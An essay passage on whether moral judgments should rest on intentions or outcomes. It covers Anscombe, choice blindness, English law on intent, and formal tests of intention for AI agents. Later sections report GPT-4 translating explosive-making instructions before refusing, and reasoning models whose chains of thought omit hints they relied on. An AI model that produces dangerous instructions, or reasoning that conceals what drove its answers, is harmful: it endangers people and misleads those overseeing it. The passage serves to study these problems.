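*Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?* (Tomasik, 2013) comes closest to explicitly defending a mix of intentions and outcomes. By "intentions" Tomasik means intentions to maximize expected value, so he is not defending the average that favored the quack. He compares praise and blame to the rewards in reinforcement learning, where a learner tries actions and comes to prefer those that bring more reward.

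His example is Mariko, who belongs to a fishing family. If she does nothing, the fish suffocate slowly. She tries to kill them quickly instead by destroying their brains, but 1 percent of the time she misses and the fish suffers for another minute, perhaps more than if she had left it alone. If suffocation has a value of 0, a quick death 1 and a miss −1, her method is worth 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98, on average. If we simply praised or blamed her for each result, she would eventually learn to keep using it, and nobody would need to ask about her intentions.

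Tomasik notes that a learner of this kind keeps a running average. After each fish, its new estimate is (1 − *a*) times the old estimate plus *a* times the latest result, where *a* is the learning rate. This has the same form as the averaging rule, with *a* as the weight on the outcome. The comparison shows how much harm a weight of one half can do. Suppose Mariko has correctly learned that her method is worth 0.98, and then she misses. With a learning rate of 0.1, her estimate falls to 0.782 and she keeps using the method. With a learning rate of 0.5, it falls to −0.01, and she goes back to letting the fish suffocate because of one unlucky stroke.

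People also need enough results to learn from. Leaders can't repeat the Cuban missile crisis to learn which policies avoid nuclear war, so Tomasik would judge them by the risk they took, even though no war followed. He would do the same when the odds are already known. Suppose one extra chicken will suffer on a factory farm if a fair coin lands heads, and two will be spared if it lands tails. Tossing the coin spares half a chicken on average, so someone who tosses it and gets heads should not be discouraged.

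Tomasik's mixed scheme therefore gives more weight to results when actions are small and frequent and mistakes do little harm, and more to expected value when we have good prior knowledge or few chances to learn. These weights are close to those given by the formula for *k*, but he also has reasons that are not in the formula. People who know that we will judge them by their expectations may adjust their beliefs to justify what they wanted to do, and results are harder to fake. But judging by results can make people too cautious. If an employee's project will earn a company between $100,000 and $300,000, with every amount in that range equally likely, a commission of half would pay her $100,000 on average. Many people would rather have a certain $90,000, so most firms reward both effort and results.

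An average of intended and actual consequences can be useful without being the true moral value of an act. Basing 60 percent of a bonus on effort and 40 percent on results may be a useful way for a manager to pay people. If a different split made them work better, she should switch to it, but the switch wouldn't make anyone's past conduct better or worse.

### Multiplying, setting limits and keeping two verdicts

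Describing how we ordinarily judge negligence and attempts, Nagel says that overall culpability seems to correspond to the *product* of the person's fault and the seriousness of the outcome. Suppose fault and seriousness each run from 0 to 1. Neglecting one's brakes is a fault of 0.1, trying to kill is a fault of 1, and a death has a seriousness of 1. The neglectful driver who kills a child then has a culpability of 0.1, and a murderer has 1. A careful driver who kills a child has a fault of 0, so his culpability is 0 however serious the outcome. Multiplying clearly improves on averaging, which gives the careful driver the same −0.5 as a failed poisoner.

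The failed poisoner also gets 0, because nobody is hurt. We could fix this by multiplying fault by 1 plus the seriousness of the outcome. She would then get 1 and a murderer 2, while the careful driver would still get 0. But the murderer would be twice as culpable as she is because of what was in the jar, a difference Lewis could not justify. Nagel also doubts that multiplying fault by outcome explains how we judge political gambles. We may go from condemning a revolutionary to praising him if the revolution succeeds, and multiplying the same fault by a different outcome cannot produce that change.

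Another approach is to set limits that an act must satisfy separately. Double effect and Rosebury's Informed Altruism both work this way, and the latter requires a good aim and a reasonable effort to be informed. The man who pushes his enemy toward the bus fails the requirement of a good aim, even if he saves a life by accident. The quack fails the requirement to be informed, however many lives he hopes to save. Separate limits prevent the trade-offs that make averaging implausible.

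These limits can be too rigid, however. Suppose Alfred gives his wife the only cure for her illness, believing it is poison. If every bad aim makes an act wrong, he acts wrongly, even though everyone else should hope that he gives it to her. A limit can also make a tiny difference decisive, since someone who narrowly fails to take reasonable care gets the same verdict as someone who takes none. And if one of the limits concerns actual results, luck can again decide whether an act was right.

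It may be better not to combine the two judgments. Zimmerman distinguishes the *scope* of a person's responsibility from its *degree*. A murderer is responsible for more things than a failed murderer, including a death, but he may be responsible to the same degree. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) likewise defines a degree of blameworthiness that takes no account of intention, and defines intention separately. David Enoch compares moral judgment to evaluating a basketball coach who must choose a player to take the last shot of a tied game. We can assess how well she chose given the odds, whether or not the ball went in, and separately record who won.

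People rarely need a single answer for every purpose, although critics will say that this approach avoids the question of whether the act was right. Someone deciding what to do needs the expected value of each option. Someone deciding whether to trust another person needs to know that person's aims and judgment, and past results can be evidence of both. The compensation a victim needs depends on the harm, even when nobody was at fault.

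The woman on the bridge caused the photographer's death while trying to save a life. She might reasonably apologize to the photographer's family and offer to help them, which Susan Wolf regards as a virtue in people who cause harm without deserving blame for it. The man who pushed his enemy clear of the wall was trying to kill him and saved him by accident. The enemy can be glad he survived and still report the man to the police for trying to kill him.

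## What self-reported intentions are worth

The man who pushed his enemy clear of a falling wall could tell the police that he saw it coming down and meant to save him. The result fits his story, and nobody else can observe his intention directly, so anyone who judges him by it has to decide how far to believe him.

A person's account of his intentions could be false in different ways. He may know what he was aiming at and lie about it. He may have deceived himself into believing a flattering description of his aim. Or he may not know why he acted, and guess in good faith. These failures need different remedies, because the threat of punishment may discourage a liar but can't help someone who believes what he is saying.

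### The price of a lie

Under the averaging rule, an act's score includes *w* times the value of what the agent intended. If we take that value from the agent's own statement, someone who overstates it by 100 raises the score by 100*w*. With equal weights, the lie adds 50 points without penalty, so an honest person who does the same thing with the same aim scores 50 points less.

We could try to deter this with a penalty. Suppose we catch one lie in ten, and when we do, we disregard the false claim and deduct a fixed number of points. A liar who overstates his aim by 100 gains 0.9 × 50, or 45 points, on average before the penalty, so the penalty must be more than 450 points for lying to lose him points on average. If he overstates it by 1,000, the penalty must be more than 4,500. No fixed penalty is large enough, because there is no limit to what people can claim to have intended.

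A statement can still be evidence. How much it is worth depends on how much more likely people are to make it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose we begin by thinking it equally likely that the man at the wall meant to save his enemy and that he meant to kill him. Nearly every rescuer would say that he was rescuing someone, but perhaps 95 percent of would-be killers would say so too. His saying it then raises the probability of a rescue only from 50 to 51 percent. A confession would be worth far more. If 5 percent of would-be killers confess and only one rescuer in a thousand does so falsely, a confession makes it 98 percent likely that he meant to kill. (These figures are invented.)

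### A speech to oneself

Blaise Pascal's *Provincial Letters* satirize Jesuit casuists, theologians who worked out how moral rules apply to particular cases. In the seventh letter, written in 1656, a monk explains their "grand method of directing the intention", which supposedly makes a sinful act acceptable by giving it a permitted purpose. A man who has been slapped must not intend revenge, but he may use his sword intending to protect his honor. A son may look forward to his father's death if he is thinking of the inheritance and does not hate his father. A gentleman who is challenged to a duel may walk to the appointed field without intending to fight one, and defend himself if his challenger attacks.

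The narrator objects that the wounded man feels only the direction of the blow. Pascal was hostile to the Jesuits, and one of their defenders, Father Daniel, later replied that intention is what often makes an action good or evil. This is easiest to accept when the action is harmless in itself, like a walk in a field, but it does not justify killing a man over a slap.

In *War and Murder*, Anscombe (1961) makes a similar charge against fellow Catholics who defended the bombing of cities. She thinks double effect is indispensable to Christian ethics, but that people have abused it since the seventeenth century because of a mistaken theory that an intention is an inner act a person can produce at will. On that theory, a bomber who wants a clear conscience only has to make "a little speech" to himself about what he means to be doing. She knew of a schoolmaster who told a boy that the inhabitants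 of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had been in the way of the bombs only by accident.

Anscombe answers that it is nonsense to pretend not to intend the means one has chosen. The terror bomber has chosen to kill civilians in order to frighten their government, and this is part of his plan whatever he says. By contrast, someone who goes to prison rather than do something wrong may know that he will lose his job, but he can truthfully say that he does not intend to lose it, because losing it does nothing to achieve his aim.

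Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) adds another argument. If the bomber recites his speech deliberately, we can ask what he intends by reciting it. Perhaps he wants to feel better about killing civilians. If a second inner speech had to settle that, we could ask the same question about it, and so on. Murphy's *The Principle of Double Effect* likewise attributes some of the doctrine's problems to a tendency to treat intention as purely psychological.

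### Stockings and faces

People can also be wrong about their reasons when they have nothing to hide. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passersby in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it had mattered, virtually everyone said no.

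Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an earlier experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, in which people had to bring together two hanging cords. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds, by tying a weight to a cord and making a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even when he pressed them. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint Maier had found to be no help. All of them credited the twirling weight and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

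Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their behavior by judging what would plausibly have caused it, much as an outsider would. In one of their tests, 152 students read an upsetting scene from a novel, with or without a passage about a baby's filthy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86 percent of those who read it thought it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect. On this view, people are right about their reasons when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, but they infer that cause rather than observe it in their own minds.

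These results do not show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to make mistakes, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot access, and a reanalysis of a related study found clear signs that participants did have some access. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptics confuse a decision with its psychological causes. On this view, even if the stockings experiment shows that people cannot introspect the causes, they may still be able to introspect the deciding. The paper also argues that skeptics confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back on a decision.

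Comparing groups, as the stocking study does, cannot show which individuals gave a false explanation. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify such individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the person's reasons. Three times in each session, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen.

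People noticed the switch at once in only 46 of the 354 trials that had one, or 13 percent. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was still no more than 26 percent. Their explanations were as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones they gave for faces they had really chosen. Some explanations must have been invented, because they cited features that only the rejected face had. Others said something true about the original choice, as when one man praised the smile of a woman who was not smiling in the photograph he was holding.

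Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) call this effect choice blindness in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*. They present it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they say no research program was then pursuing. According to The Psychologist, Johansson told The Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the switch but were too polite to mention it, though the interviews were themselves self-reports. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) apply the method to investments and pensions in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*. They report that in earlier experiments many people failed to notice the switch even when researchers allowed for attention, engagement and social pressure.

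All of this is consistent with people knowing what they are aiming at. The shoppers did not know why the pair on the right seemed best, but they knew they were trying to pick the best pair. Ignorance of causes casts more doubt on what people say about their motives. Jane, the informer who tells the police where a fugitive is hiding, surely knows that she intends the police to find him, but she could easily be wrong about whether revenge or public spirit moved her to do it. Choice blindness does raise doubt about the aims people report after the event, because they may fit their explanation to whatever they now seem to have chosen.

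### Asking why

If an intention is not an inner speech, we need another account of what it is. In *Intention*, Anscombe proposes that people act intentionally when the question "Why?", asked as a request for their reason for acting, applies to what they are doing. The man at the pump might answer that he is moving his arm up and down to pump, pumping to fill the cistern, and filling the cistern to earn his wage. Each answer gives something that the previous one is a means to, and the questions stop when he reaches something he wants for itself. If we ask why he is making a clicking noise and he says he had not noticed it, the question does not apply, and he is not making the noise intentionally.

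The man's answers describe how his actions serve his aims, and other people can check that description against what he does. If his aim is to fill the cistern for a wage, pumping makes sense. But suppose there is a clean well beside the poisoned one, it is easier to pump from, and his employer would pay him the same for using it. His answers then no longer explain why he is using the poisoned well, and we have reason to think he has left something out.

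### The bus and the wall

The man at the wall says he pushed his enemy to save him. If this is false, he was trying to push his enemy under a bus. We can test his story by asking what he would have done if he had believed there was no bus, or that the wall was sound.

| What he believes | A bus is coming | No bus is coming |
|---|---|---|
| The wall is falling | a rescuer or a killer might push | only a rescuer would push |
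| The wall is sound | only a killer would push | neither would push |

If he knew about both the bus and the wall, we can't infer his aim from the push alone, because either aim could explain it. We need evidence about the other situations. If he had his back to the wall and could not have known it was falling, he had no reason to push his enemy to safety. If a camera shows him waiting behind his enemy for ten minutes, doing nothing while the road is empty and stepping forward only as a bus approaches, he was behaving as a killer would.

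His precautions are also evidence of what he intended. A rescuer who saw the bus would want to keep his enemy out of its path, perhaps by pulling him along the pavement or keeping hold of his coat. A lack of precautions is weaker evidence, because he may have had only half a second to act, and careless rescuers neglect precautions too. It would be more revealing if he had taken steps to make his enemy's death more likely, for instance by choosing a stop where the express bus goes past at full speed.

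Finally, we can look at what the man did next. His enemy is lying unhurt between the rubble and the road. If the man was trying to save him, he has succeeded and has no reason to do more than help him up. If he was trying to kill him, he has failed and may try again, since people tend to keep looking for ways to achieve what they intend.

Suppose he simply walks away, as 60 percent of would-be killers and 5 percent of rescuers would, which makes this 12 times as likely if he meant to kill. His statement to the police had slightly lowered the probability that he meant to kill from 50 percent, but the two pieces of evidence together raise it to about 92 percent. The calculation assumes that would-be killers who walk away are as likely as others to deny their intention. The result could also be wrong in his case, since he may have been in shock. And if he had stayed to help, he might still have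 tried to kill and then regretted it.

Someone who expects an investigation can fake some of this evidence, for example by shouting a warning a moment too late. But the most convincing way to look like a rescuer is to pull his enemy out of the road, and a killer can't do that without abandoning the killing. Behavior is better evidence than a statement when faking the behavior would defeat the agent's purpose.

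### How English law proves intention

Courts regularly decide what defendants intended without relying on their word. If English prosecutors charge the man at the wall with attempted murder, they must prove that he intended to kill. Under section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967, the jury must draw proper inferences from all the evidence to decide whether he intended or foresaw a result. It need not infer that he did merely because the result was a natural and probable consequence of his actions. His own account is part of the evidence, but the jury can reject it, and can find that he intended to kill even if he says nothing.

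Parliament was responding to *DPP v Smith* (1960), in which the House of Lords had upheld a murder conviction based on what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Section 8 returns the focus to what was in the defendant's own mind. What a reasonable person would have foreseen is still useful evidence, since most people foresee obvious consequences, but the defendant may not have.

Intention is harder to establish when the defendant was probably not aiming at the harm. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing his skull and killing him. The prosecution did not claim that he wanted to kill or seriously injure the child, but murder requires an intention to do one or the other. The trial judge told the jury that they could infer intention if the father had realized there was a substantial risk of serious injury. The House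 of Lords held that this was too broad and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. In such cases, a jury may find intention only if it is sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant knew this.

The rule is easier to apply than a test of aims, because it is often easier to prove what someone must have known than what he wanted. It applies only when the harm was not the defendant's purpose, so a sniper who shoots at someone from a great distance intends to kill even if he will probably miss.

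But the rule may also change the meaning of "intention". The tactical bomber is virtually certain that his bombs will kill the children, although their deaths are a side effect of his plan. If foreseeing a virtual certainty *is* intending it, the legal meaning of intention is close to Sidgwick's and lacks the distinction that double effect requires. If such foresight is only evidence of intention, a jury could still decide that he did not intend the deaths. The Court of Appeal took the second view in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), though it saw little practical difference between the two.

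In 1961, Anscombe complained that English law did not usually distinguish intended from foreseen consequences. She thought this had led a judge to talk nonsense about doctors whose pain-relieving drugs shorten a patient's life. Because he could not say that such a doctor foresees the death without intending it, he had to say that the drug was not really the cause.

### The benefit of the doubt

Outside court, people often decide what someone intended before they hear any evidence about it. In *Presumed Innocent?*, Levine, Mikhail and Leslie told adults about Hank, who turns a trolley away from five people and toward one. Of the 60 participants who read nothing about his intention, 59 said he threw the switch to save the five. The result was almost the same among participants who read that he wanted to save them (53 of 54). Even among those who read that he wanted to kill the one, 18 of 55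 said he was trying to save the five.

In a second experiment, Hank saves one person by killing five, and 54 of the 57 people who read nothing about his intention still said that he was trying to save the one. This suggests that people did not think well of his intention merely because he had saved more lives than he took. Only 30 percent thought that his action was permissible. The 2015 inference model would rate a good intention as less likely here, since it treats the number of deaths he accepts as evidence of what he wants. Participants may have agreed so closely because they had to choose either saving or killing as his purpose and could not answer that they were unsure.

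Levine and colleagues found a weaker version of the same tendency in children aged about three to six. In their story, Sally puts up a gate that keeps a squirrel away from five children's cookies but sends it to eat another child's cookie. When the story did not mention her intention, 66 percent of the children said that she had not made the one child sad on purpose, compared with 60 percent when they heard that she wanted to save the five cookies and 14 percent when they heard that she wanted the squirrel to eat the one. Most of these children lived in one county in New Jersey, and the researchers note that people who see more deliberate harm might be less likely to assume good intentions.

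This seems to conflict with the Knobe effect, in which people call a harmful side effect intentional. Levine and colleagues point out that the chairman in Knobe's scenario gives people information about his attitude by saying he does not care about the environment. They add that the effect is much weaker when researchers ask about someone's intention instead of whether the person acted intentionally.

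Presuming good intentions is sensible where most people mean well, but it can greatly change what we conclude from the same evidence. Suppose 98 percent of people who push someone away from a falling wall are trying to help. If we start from that figure rather than 50 percent, there is only about a 20 percent chance that the man who walked away meant to kill. Bystanders who don't know about the quarrel could reasonably believe him, while a detective who has read his threatening letters could reasonably suspect him.

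### What the agent still knows best

None of these objections implies that people should discover their own intentions by watching themselves. Anscombe compares a man shopping from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list does not match what is in the basket, the mistake is in the detective's record, but if the shopper's list does not match, the mistake is in the shopping. A statement of intention is like the shopper's list. Someone who says "I'm going to block shaft A" is not predicting his behavior from evidence about himself, and if he walks to shaft B by mistake, he was still right about what he intended.

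Sincere people have real authority on what they are doing and what they plan to do next, but less on what caused them to want to do it. Their accounts are more useful if they give them before the outcome is known. A rescue team that writes down its plan in advance can still lie about its aims, but it can't adjust its stated aims to fit what happened. If the plan requires blocking a shaft, the team can't truthfully say that it doesn't intend to block the shaft.

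Sometimes only the agent can settle what he intends. Anscombe accepts that a man pumping poisoned water into a house who does not care whether the household is poisoned may look and behave exactly like one who is delighted about it. If the second man is pumping partly in order to poison them, he intends their deaths and the first man does not. If a standard made this difference decisive, nobody but the agent could check its verdict. Someone applying the expected-value standard does not need to know which man is at the pump, because both put the household in the same danger.

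## Whether an artificial agent can intend an outcome, and how to tell

Suppose a water company replaces the man at the pump with an artificial agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. A sensor detects poison in the water, and the system keeps pumping. Only the man could settle whether he was pumping partly to kill the household, but engineers can record what happens inside the software and run it again without the poison. These tests can reveal the system's intention only if it has one, and people disagree about whether it can.

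On the mentalist view, an intention is a state of mind, and AI systems do not have minds of the right kind. A man who intends to fill a cistern knows what water is and wants something from filling it, whereas a program may produce the sentence "I am going to fill the cistern" only because such sentences were common in the text it learned from. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues note in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) that the AI researcher Murray Shanahan warns against applying words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" to AI systems.

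*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case about automated trades at roughly 250 times the going rate. Because the trading programs always gave the same output for the same input, the court considered what the programmer intended when he wrote the program.

On the functional view, an intention is whatever plays the right part in choosing and carrying out plans. Michael Bratman's account of intention as commitment to a plan fits this view and does not require a brain. Ashton adds that crows in New Caledonia make hooks to pull out grubs, that bees send scouts to compare sites for a new colony, and that companies can commit crimes. He acknowledges the reply that companies have intentions only because the people in them do. The crows are better evidence that intention need not be human, but a mentalist can answer that a crow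 is a living animal with a mind.

The functional view can also seem too broad. A thermostat stops heating a room if someone lights a fire there, yet few people would say that it intends the room to be warm. A functionalist can require more, such as that the system model what each available act would cause and choose between plans on that basis. A mentalist could then agree about which effects explain the system's choice but refuse to call them intended. Knowing which effects explain the choice would be enough to predict what the system will do next, though perhaps not to blame it.

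### When the result would have happened anyway

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner define intention functionally in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Their definition starts from a causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. In the trolley case, the variable *A* is 1 if a bystander pulls the lever and 0 otherwise. Five people die if *A* is 0, and one dies if *A* is 1. The agent has probabilities for whatever it is unsure about and a utility function, which assigns a number to every way things could turn out. Like the 2015 model of Hank at the switch, the definition assumes that the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

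We can test whether an agent intends to affect certain results of its act by supposing that those results would happen whatever it did. If a different act would then be better for the agent, it acted in order to affect those results.

In their example, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is going to have lunch with Sibella, because Rufus stands between him and an inheritance. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, and going to jail is worth −200. If the bomb is certain to kill both diners and Louis has a 20 percent chance of going to jail, planting it is worth 100 − 40, or 60, and not planting it is worth 0. In another version, Louis wants both diners dead and each death is worth 50, so planting the bomb is again worth 60. The table gives the value of *not* planting it.

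| Who would die anyway | Louis wants only Rufus dead | Louis wants both dead |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

If Louis wants only Rufus dead, he has no reason to plant the bomb if Rufus is going to die anyway, so he intends to affect whether Rufus dies. Sibella's death is a side effect, because he would plant the bomb even if she were going to die anyway. If he wants both dead, he loses his reason to plant the bomb only when both deaths are guaranteed. The definition therefore counts a result as intended if it belongs to a *smallest* set of results that, if guaranteed, would remove his reason for acting. Both deaths are then intended when he wants both, but Sibella's is not when he wants only Rufus dead, since guaranteeing Rufus's death is enough to remove his reason.

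A surgeon may operate to affect whether a patient lives without intending the death that follows. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the intended outcome is the best one the agent thought possible, which here is the patient's recovery. They admit that "hopes" is often a better word than "intends" when success is unlikely, as when someone buys a lottery ticket.

The answer can also depend on which alternatives we compare the chosen act with. Daniel, a philanthropist, can fund either 5 schools and 4 clinics or 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either program costs 1 to run. He chooses the first program, which is worth 8. If the number of schools were fixed at 5 whatever he chose, the other program would be worth 5 + 5 − 1, or 9, so under the test he intends to affect the schools. If the number of clinics were fixed at 4, the other program would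 be worth 2 + 4 − 1, or 5, so under the test he does not intend to affect the clinics. This seems wrong, since he cares about both equally. If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, both count as intended. That comparison is natural for a philanthropist, but "doing nothing" may have no clear meaning for a system that runs all day.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blame separately. It depends on how much more likely the agent's act made a bad result than an alternative would have, with a reduction if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

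degree of blameworthiness = increase in probability × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ *N*

Here *N* is greater than the cost of any available act, and a larger *N* makes cost matter less. If the agent had several alternatives, we use the one that gives the highest blameworthiness. Louis's bomb raised the probability of Sibella's death from 0 to 1, and leaving it at home would have involved no extra effort or danger. He is therefore fully blameworthy for her death whether or not he intended it. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. If that cost is 90 and *N* is 100, Bob's blameworthiness for Tom's death is 1 × 10 ÷ 100, or 0.1.

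The probabilities need not be the agent's own. If a doctor was too lazy to read a drug's warnings, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities the doctor should have had. They do not combine blameworthiness and intention into one score because they think it is unclear how to.

### Testing a machine by guaranteeing its goal

Ward and colleagues find two faults in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention, which equates the intended outcome with the best possible one. An algorithm that recommends videos might get a reward if the user watches. The best result for the algorithm is that the user falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot make this happen. The definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only in the case where the user is asleep. It therefore counts as intended an outcome the algorithm cannot influence, and excludes the ordinary viewing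 that explains the algorithm's recommendations.

Ward and colleagues propose that an agent intends an outcome if some other act would be just as good for the agent, provided that act were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car too. He would not light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get it. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway, so its destruction is a side effect. For agents with several reasons, the full definition uses a smallest set of outcomes and the smallest set of circumstances in which they matter. For example, a recommendation algorithm does not intend a sleeping user to leave the app running, because the user would do so whatever it recommended.

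It is hard to know what an AI system believes or values, so Ward and colleagues also define intention in terms of behavior. We guarantee an outcome and see whether the system acts differently. This is like asking what the man at the wall would have done with no bus coming, except that researchers can actually put a machine in the other situation. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went to the end of the level, which suggests that it had not been going there to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route.

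Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help. When the researchers instructed it to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped if the user had already said "banana" and kept hinting if the user had said "apple".

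Another of their examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive and named it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognized what the instructions were for until it saw the name. Alternatively, the name may have led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. In either case, the added sentence not only guaranteed the outcome but also gave GPT-4 new information or changed its priorities.

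### Legal intent and double effect in code

Ashton bases his definitions on criminal law. For a system to intend a result directly, it must have been able to act otherwise, be able to observe or infer the result, foresee that its act could cause it, and aim at it. Ashton treats it as evidence of an aim if the system had another option that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. This test would help a court that cannot find an explicit goal in a program, but it seems too broad. The man at the pump could have stopped, which would have made the household less likely to drink poison. By this test he directly intends to poison them, although the poisoning is only a side effect of earning his wage.

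Ashton does want to treat side effects separately. His definition of *oblique* intent covers side effects that the agent is almost certain will follow from the act, as in *Woollin*, and those that are almost certain to follow if the plan succeeds. Suppose someone plants a bomb on a plane to collect insurance, and the bomb has a 30 percent chance of exploding. The passengers will probably survive, but they will almost certainly die if the plan works, so the bomber obliquely intends their deaths. He does so even if the police have secretly sold him a fake bomb. Ashton thinks oblique intent is especially important for algorithms, because they are more likely to do harm as a side effect of pursuing a goal than by aiming at it. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds it to existing formal definitions without requiring knowledge of the agent's utilities.

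A program that follows the doctrine of double effect must distinguish means from side effects. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) express the doctrine's four conditions in formal logic. They replace the requirement of a proportionately serious reason with a requirement that the net benefit exceed a chosen amount. To determine whether a harm is a means, the program deletes every statement about the things involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect would still follow.

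In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's simulations, a trolley threatens two people. Turning the trolley onto a side track passes the test because it still saves the two when the program deletes the person on that track. Pushing someone in front of the trolley fails because nothing stops the trolley once the program deletes that person. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the test is less intuitive when the same objects appear in both effects.

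In these simulations, the program starts from a statement that it ought to save the two people and derives from this that it intends to, so the simulations do not discover an intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that to apply the doctrine to other systems, we need information about what those systems intend, not just their utilities. For example, two self-driving cars may each hit a dog to avoid a person, but if one of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill this one, it violates the doctrine. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also point out that most people would value winning a million dollars highly but do not intend to win it, because they know how unlikely it is.

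Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could reply that liking to kill dogs is a difference in utility, and that their definition also uses probabilities. This is a good reply if somebody can supply the utilities and probabilities. If the system is a black box, we may only be able to ask it what it intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that we would then be relying on its honesty.

### What a language model may not supply

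Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that agents do not simply "have" complete probabilities and utilities, and that constructing them takes a lot of computation. A language model may have no stable utilities to construct. Suppose a model recommends whichever of two plans a request lists first. No single ranking of the plans fits its answers to both orderings. A utility function that also values being listed first would fit them, but we would ordinarily call that preference a quirk of the model rather than an aim.

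A language model's goal may also come from its instructions. GPT-4 pursued "banana" because its instructions gave it that goal, and different instructions would have given it a different one. It therefore makes more sense to ask what a model intends under particular instructions than what it intends in general. Models' answers are also usually partly random, so a single changed answer may be due to chance. If a model advises calling an ambulance in 90 of 100 runs, but in only 15 of 100 when one is already coming, that difference is much better evidence of what it intends than a single pair of answers.

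Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 adapts to enough different tasks for their test to apply approximately. But they prove that behavior reveals an agent's own intentions only for an agent that always chooses the best available policy and changes its behavior only when it benefits. They conclude that it is unclear how far language models meet the first condition. A model that answers differently because of an irrelevant change in wording violates the second. Later, more capable models may come closer to choosing the best policy, but even a very capable model could adopt whatever goal its latest instructions give it.

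### Reasons that the reasoning leaves out

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text often contains a plan, so it looks like strong evidence of intention. In another of Ward and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 wrote that it had to make the user say "monkey" before it could get them to say "banana", and then steered the conversation accordingly.

A chain of thought is *faithful* to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. Researchers can test this by asking a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and researchers can check whether the chain of thought mentions it. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models used planted hints, but only a minority of their reasoning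 traces mentioned using them. The survey also describes a 2023 experiment in which the correct answer to every example question came first. Models followed the pattern, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers favored the stockings on the right.

Models trained to reason at length do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three of them, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without this training. However, that study used only hints that push a model to agree with the user. The title of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) suggests that how the hint reaches the model also matters.

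Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and defends it with different arguments. For instance, it might say yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether the first is shorter. Models that reason at length were again more faithful, but not entirely.

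A chain of thought can omit a hint the model relied on without the rest of the reasoning being false, but what it mentions is better evidence than what it omits. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model mentions a hint in 30 percent of the cases where it relied on it and in 2 percent of the cases where it did not. If we start out thinking the model is equally likely to have relied on the hint or not, a mention raises the probability that it did to about 94 percent, while the lack of a mention lowers it only to about 42 percent. In the same way, a plan to do harm in the chain of thought is serious evidence that the system intends harm, but the absence of such a plan is only weak evidence that it does not.

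### Grading the reasoning

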